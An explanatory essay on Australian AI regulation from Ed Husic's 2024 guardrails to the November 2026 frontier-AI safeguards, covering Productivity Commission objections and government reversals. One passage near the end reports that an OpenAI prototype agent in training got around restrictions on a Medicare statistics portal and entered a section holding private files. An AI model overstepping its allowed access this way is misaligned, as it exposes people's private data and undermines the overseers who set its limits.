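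Some of Mealy's examples are dated, such as ChatGPT's trouble with the letters in "strawberry". Her main point still holds, because even a much more accurate system can be wrong about a particular person, and someone who trusts it too much will not check. Mealy supported regulation but objected to pairing it with a campaign to increase AI use. She wanted people to learn when AI is the wrong tool.

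Husic aimed partly to make AI more trustworthy through testing, human oversight and a right to complain. If the guardrails did that, Mealy's objection would be much weaker. But a government that measures success by adoption has a reason to reassure people whether or not the systems have improved, and letting developers certify themselves could provide that reassurance.

Other critics thought Husic was neglecting AI development in Australia. Toby Walsh, who had served on the expert group and welcomed the guardrails, said that "the biggest risk is that Australia misses out". He wanted more money for fundamental science and compared Australia unfavourably with Canada. InnovationAus' *Husic defends govt's track record on AI investment* put Canada's AI investment at $2.7 billion, South Korea's at $10.4 billion and Singapore's at $1.1 billion.

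Husic replied that he had championed a $1 billion target for critical technologies within the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment fund. "I don't think a billion dollars is anything to sneeze at," he said, and he told firms to come forward with solid business cases. This only partly answered the complaint, because the target also covered technologies other than AI, and a fund that seeks a return from companies is a poor substitute for research grants. The latest federal budget had provided $39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability. In December 2024 he announced that the government would write a national plan to increase AI capability, which suggests he saw some merit in the criticism.

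### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

The most serious challenge to Husic's argument came after he had lost his portfolio. On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission released an interim report advising the government to pause the mandatory guardrails and first check existing laws for gaps that AI had exposed. The commission recommended amending those laws to fix any gaps and passing AI-specific law only as a last resort. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve".

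The commission prefers technology-neutral law, which targets a harm however it comes about. A ban on discriminating against women in hiring, for example, should apply whether an employer screens CVs with software or by hand. Rules written only for AI may leave loopholes for other methods and discourage firms from using AI even where it is safer.

In its final report that December, the Productivity Commission praised the guardrails as voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. It said the proposal took too little account of what existing or technology-neutral law could do, and could classify common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk. It also said the proposal regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which do not prevent harm directly and which some industries already have to follow.

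The objection about ChatGPT is a strong argument against treating general-purpose models so broadly, but a narrower definition would have answered it. The complaint about processes is less convincing, because duties to inform people and keep records would have made existing law, such as discrimination law, easier to use. Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society told the commission that the complexity and opacity of AI made existing laws "extremely difficult" to apply. The commission accepted that neutral rules sometimes fall short, and gave the example of cars, which must meet national design standards before anyone can import them. It did not think anyone had yet shown that neutral rules fall short for AI in general.

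The commission used the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as evidence that regulation can do damage. Studies it cited found that after the law took effect, European technology ventures attracted 24 per cent less investment relative to American ones, and the number of new apps entering the market fell by half. These findings justify caution about compliance costs. But the GDPR covers personal data in almost every business, so it is a poor guide to the cost of rules for high-risk AI. Most of the studies also measured only short-term effects.

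The interim report's best-known number was $116 billion, the amount that AI would probably add to the economy over the next decade. Many readers could take this for the price of regulating, but the calculation has nothing to do with regulation. The commission assumed that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 70 per cent of those, or 14 per cent of economic activity. It multiplied this by a productivity gain of 16.4 per cent:

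14% × 16.4% ≈ 2.3%

This is the gain in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. The commission divided it by labour's share of income, 0.53, to reach a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity. That rise would be worth about $116 billion, based on Australia's GDP of $2.67 trillion. The commission stressed that the estimate was uncertain. A gain of 0.5 per cent, at the low end of other studies, would be worth $26 billion. The estimate may also be too low, because the commission's evidence on individual tasks came mostly from older AI models.

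None of these inputs depends on whether Australia has an AI law. If guardrails deterred enough firms to cut the 70 per cent to 65, the total would fall by about $8 billion, and it would rise by the same amount if they reassured enough firms to lift the figure to 75. The commission agreed with Husic that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to adopt AI, but it thought existing law was the better way to achieve this. The Gradient Institute (2025), whose head had also served on the expert group, called the draft recommendations "fundamentally flawed" because they implicitly treated AI as a conventional technology.

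Husic replied within days in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Sakkal (2025), in *Split in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Abandon AI Laws*, quoted him as saying that it took "exceptionally confident logic" to reject an economy-wide approach to a technology likely to affect every part of the economy. After nearly two years of consultation, he had concluded that it was "better to get a solid framework up front". He predicted that the alternative, a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach", would force the government to change course later.

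The breadth of AI does not settle whether Australia needs a single Act, because a technology used across the economy also falls under many existing laws. Husic's point about timing is stronger, because businesses that adjust to one amended law after another may face more disruption than a single Act would cause, and people can suffer harm while the government amends each law. Labor senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who had researched medical AI before entering Parliament, told Sakkal that she was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model because it would hold back a local AI industry. Other opponents said an Australian law would achieve little because the major AI companies were overseas. That is a fair doubt about duties on developers, but Australian law can reach most of the employers, banks and insurers that use AI on Australians.

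The commission's plan would avoid dealing with problems one at a time as they appeared if agencies looked for gaps in the law before people got hurt. By December 2025, the government had already dropped the guardrails, and the commission knew of only three completed reviews, by the health department, the medicines regulator and Treasury. The medicines regulator had found its legislation largely suitable for AI, though many of its findings called for more review.

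## May 2025 to November 2026: his criticism from the backbench

Husic kept his seat in Parliament when he lost the portfolio, and he began criticising the government's record almost at once. In his first major interview after his removal, on the ABC's *Insiders* in May 2025, he said Labor had to "burn through the timidity that has shackled us in the first term". Riley reported in *Ed Husic* that he was calling for a long-term growth agenda built on technology. His complaint was more about economic ambition in general than about the unfinished guardrails.

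Riley thought Husic deserved part of the blame. He wrote that the minister's office spent its first two years on quantum computing, ending in a $940 million investment in the company PsiQuantum, and then concentrated on regulating AI and neglected the AI industry. This slightly oversimplifies the chronology, because Husic opened his consultation on AI rules in June 2023, a year into the job. Husic needed his colleagues' support to get a new law for the whole economy, but Riley wrote that he had failed to win it for his plans and that professional relationships had deteriorated.

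### A firmer call for an AI Act

Husic told the *Australian Financial Review*'s AI summit in June 2025 that "we should at least have our own AI Act," but said he did not know if it would happen in the new parliamentary term. This was a firmer position than he had taken as minister, when he published three ways to legislate the guardrails and declined to choose between them. ABC News later described his plan as minister as a standalone act, but he had not publicly committed to one before he left office.

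According to Information Age, he told the summit that Australia had a "Swiss cheese landscape" of rules, and that a single Act would encourage companies to think ahead about risks and be open about them. He also thought it unwise for Australia to wait for a global approach, because governments were too paralysed or divided to agree on one. Parliament could instead fill the gaps in Australia's rules one law at a time, but someone would have to notice each gap first. A general duty to look for risks would apply in the meantime.

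On the same panel, Husic blamed "hard heads" in Treasury for limiting Australia's technology development, InnovationAus reported. The publication also noted that his own two-year consultation had not yet produced anything enforceable.

Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, gave his first major speech as minister at the same summit. Ayres wanted Australia to "lean in" to AI and "realise the opportunities where we can and regulate where we must". He promised to work with unions on giving employees more say in how their workplaces used AI. None of this ruled out an AI Act, but Ayres was putting adoption first.

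### The government changes course

By August the disagreement had spread among Labor's members of Parliament. *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* (Sakkal, 2025) cited four government sources, two of them ministers, who said Labor was moving away from new laws on the harms of AI. Ayres was working on a lighter approach, based mostly on existing law, that would avoid red tape and protect Treasurer Jim Chalmers' focus on productivity.

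Husic and Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who opposed his model, were the public faces of the split, but the unions had more votes behind them. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, which has influence over dozens of Labor MPs, wanted a law to bar AI from businesses that could not reach agreement with their workers. This was much stricter than Husic's guardrails, which would have let an employer use a hiring tool without anyone's consent as long as the employer met its duties. The opposition, business groups and the Productivity Commission were pushing against stricter regulation. Chalmers said he wanted a "sensible middle path".

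Outside Labor, Greens senator David Shoebridge called it "shameful" that the government had dropped Husic's project. Dave Lemphers, who runs the Australian AI company Maincode, was unconcerned about an AI law because he expected its rules to be either too broad to be practical or too narrow to affect his business, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). Excessive breadth is a reasonable criticism of the 2024 proposal, which covered every general-purpose model regardless of size.

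Ayres told the same conference that regulation "requires precision" and that the government would take its time. Chalmers then postponed the argument by announcing a review of gaps in the law, which would come before any decision on an AI Act. InnovationAus' *News Wrap* said the review seemed to continue the analysis done over two years under Husic. In his 2023 discussion paper, Husic had already asked where the gaps were.

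The decision came in the National AI Plan of December 2025, in which the government relied on existing laws and dropped the mandatory guardrails. The plan concentrated on "capturing the economic opportunities of AI", according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of experts' comments. A week or so earlier the government had announced an AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. (Andrew Charlton is the assistant minister for the digital economy.)

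In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ferguson asked Ayres what had persuaded him that Australians could do without tougher rules. He replied, "I think this is the safest option for Australia." When she said the government had not always thought so, he said it had worked through a process, the technology was evolving and Australia was watching other governments. He conceded that for now the institute, with nearly $30 million in funding, would only advise. He said existing regulators would act, and "where they need more powers, they'll get them from this government."

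An institute that can test advanced models is useful, and Husic's proposal had not included one. But it does not replace the guardrails, because its advice could not oblige a software firm to check a hiring tool for bias. If regulators lacked the power to require this, they would have to wait for Parliament. Ayres also did not explain to Ferguson what had been wrong with the earlier proposal. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the government had abandoned it "with almost no explanation".

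### Whether Australia "blinked"

Husic gave his own explanation in June 2026, telling the ABC's investigative programme *Four Corners* that "we blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said the Trump administration and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws and its eSafety Commissioner, and that the government "figured we'd duck that fight". He called the result a "180-degree turn" and feared that future generations would judge it harshly.

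Ayres told the programme that the shift had nothing to do with the Trump administration. He pointed to Labor's law restricting social media for children under 16 as proof that the party would regulate big technology companies.

That law is weaker evidence than it looks, because Parliament passed it in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. The government did show some resolve by bringing it into force while he was president. But Husic claimed that the quarrel over social media had made ministers unwilling to start another, so the facts fit both men's accounts.

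The timing of the first pause supports Husic's account. Early in 2025, Riley reported that the government had stopped work on the guardrails because of Trump's change of direction. Husic was still the minister and had not yet been demoted, so he had no grievance over it. That February, US Vice-President JD Vance announced a relaxation of AI regulation at an AI summit in Paris. As a member of cabinet at the time, Husic was well placed to know what worried his colleagues.

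Husic was not in the ministry when the government made the final decision, though, and by then it had other reasons to drop the guardrails. The sources who spoke to Sakkal in August 2025 described a government preoccupied with productivity, and the Productivity Commission had just advised it to pause. Ministers were also seeking investment, and Charlton was about to lead a delegation to the United States to meet OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Fear of Trump probably helped to stall the guardrails in early 2025, but there is much less evidence that it led the government to drop them that December. The motives also overlap, since a government seeking billions of dollars from American companies has an economic reason to avoid a fight with Washington.

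In a separate argument against legislating, Ayres told *Four Corners* he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act developed in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, "let alone 2030". AI does change quickly enough to make some rules outdated. The computing threshold that Husic's department had considered for advanced models, for example, could soon have covered too many models or missed dangerous ones. But duties to test a system, keep records and let people complain do not depend on a particular technology, and Parliament can leave thresholds to regulations that ministers update.

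The government's alternative also relied on existing privacy law, and its National AI Plan had cited Australia's "robust privacy protections". Ed Santow, the former human rights commissioner who had advised Husic, told the programme that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and that most of it predated the internet. He thought updating it was probably the biggest step the government could take to protect people from misuse of their personal information. Parliament could do that without passing an AI Act, so Santow's criticism counts against Ayres's confidence in existing law more than it supports Husic's remedy.

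### Bargaining with foreign AI companies

In February 2026, while the argument over an Act went on, Husic also said the government should require AI giants to give Australian businesses privileged access to their technology as a condition of approving their investments. Mizen (2026), in *Husic*, reported that he also wanted public money for local AI development. He worried that in a "frenzy" of data-centre building, the government would lose sight of how Australian industry and universities would benefit.

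The idea resembles the access for Australian scientists that Sam Altman promised him in 2023, but a company that broke an investment condition could face penalties. The Treasurer can already attach conditions to many foreign investments, so the government would not have to wait for an AI Act.

Australia had bargaining power because data centres need large amounts of energy and water in a stable country. Santow noted that the country must also be free of American restrictions on buying advanced chips. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a $25 billion investment in Australia. Industry sources told *Four Corners* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted 5 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and eventually 20. Former chief scientist Alan Finkel said 20 gigawatts would require raising the country's electricity output by about 60 per cent. Anthropic would not comment on the figures.

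But a condition on investment applies only to companies that invest. A developer could avoid it by selling its model to Australians from servers overseas, and a demanding condition would give companies a reason to build elsewhere. It would also not help a job applicant whom an AI system had wrongly rejected. The proposal dealt with Australia's share of the benefits, and it complemented the guardrails rather than replacing them.

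In March the government published national expectations for data centres. It offered faster consideration to projects with economic, green-energy and national-interest benefits, and Ayres said this would prevent a "race to the bottom" on water and electricity. Husic objected that the expectations were not binding. *Is Labor Trusting Big Tech Too Much?* (Armstrong, 2026) quoted his view that asking foreign companies to build Australian values into their models was "a terrific rhetorical sweetener" that would melt "in the heat of big tech obstinacy". His criticism was a little unfair on electricity and water, because faster consideration is a real incentive, but the government had no comparable reward or penalty to influence the values built into overseas models.

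### "Doomed to failure", and the July framework

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took charge of AI policy in July 2026, shortly before Labor's national conference. According to *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026), some in the party wanted legal exemptions and little regulation to attract the leading AI companies, while others wanted to shut the technology out.

On 14 July, the day before Albanese was due to set out his framework at the University of Sydney, Husic told Sky News that giving big technology companies social licence, meaning public acceptance of what they do, was a path "sadly doomed to failure". He was attacking the idea of trusting the companies, not predicting that the whole framework would fail. He said self-regulation had not worked over "a couple of decades", which must refer to the internet industry in general, since companies have sold generative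 AI for only a few years. He also repeated the point he had made after Bletchley Park, that self-regulation would not work financially because none of the firms would bring in guardrails unless the others did too. Michael West Media's *‘Getting this right’* (2026) reported the remarks.

Albanese partly answered this objection in his speech. "We can set the terms, we can determine AI's social licence," he said, and he wished the world had acted on social media ten years earlier. He announced an Office of AI in his own department and promised to put "clear, consistent, and mandatory" standards to Parliament the following year. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that the standards would build on the data-centre expectations Husic had criticised as unenforceable in March.

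Ministers had also taken up much the same economic argument that Husic had made for two years as minister. Albanese said getting the rules right would make Australia more attractive to investors. Charlton told Middleton that the country would take advantage of AI only if government could guarantee "safety and public confidence".

The framework was still much narrower than his guardrails. Albanese said he was not trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" (Capital Brief, *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*). That afternoon the ABC's Patricia Karvelas asked Ayres whether Husic had been right about guardrails, since the government now seemed to be following him. Ayres did not answer yes or no (*Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*). He said the government would legislate standards for large data centres on matters such as energy, water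 and community benefit. An employer could have kept using a biased hiring tool without breaching these standards, and when Karvelas asked about AI in workplaces, Ayres referred her to existing industrial relations law.

### The Medicare breach and the November safeguards

By then an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into an Australian government website. In June 2026, during its training, a prototype model tried to access a portal of statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got around the restrictions and entered a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

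The government had anticipated this general kind of trouble in the National AI Plan. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected AI to "create new and unknown threats" and said they were preparing for incidents. But that preparation is of limited use when the company involved takes about three months to report an incident.

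On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, and set up a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to:

- let independent evaluators examine their models
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

White added in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

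The government released a rapid review of the breach the same day and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider compulsory reporting when an AI system misbehaves or causes a cyber incident, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Accepting it commits the government only to considering these measures, though it had already promised compulsory reporting.

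Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although the European Union's AI Act already had special duties for the most capable models. The announcement was also in tension with Ayres's doubts in June about an act developed in 2026. Ayres could fairly reply that a short law aimed at a few companies is easier to keep up to date than one for the whole economy.

The November safeguards are tougher than Husic's 2024 proposal in one important respect, because they require outside evaluation, whereas his department would have let developers certify themselves. Richard Marles, a minister who had been at Bletchley Park with Husic and whom Husic blamed for his own removal, told reporters that AI models needed "independent assessment".

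The new plan also responds more directly to what happened in June. The 2024 guardrails would have covered OpenAI as the developer of a general-purpose model, and required it to test for dangerous capabilities and disclose the training of a very advanced model. But most of the duties applied to AI that was being brought to market or already in use, and the prototype was still in training. The department's reporting rules mainly covered deployers telling developers about failures, and authorities requesting records. Rapid notice to the government would have been more useful in this case.

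The November plan offers far less for the high-risk uses that Husic emphasised in 2024. He wanted duties to depend on how AI was used, whereas the new duties depend on how advanced the developer's models are. Neither a supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants nor the small software firm that sold it the tool is a frontier AI company. Even if the tool ran on OpenAI's latest model, an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities might not check whether the chain was marking down women who had taken career breaks. A rejected applicant would have only discrimination law to rely on.

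The government had not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).
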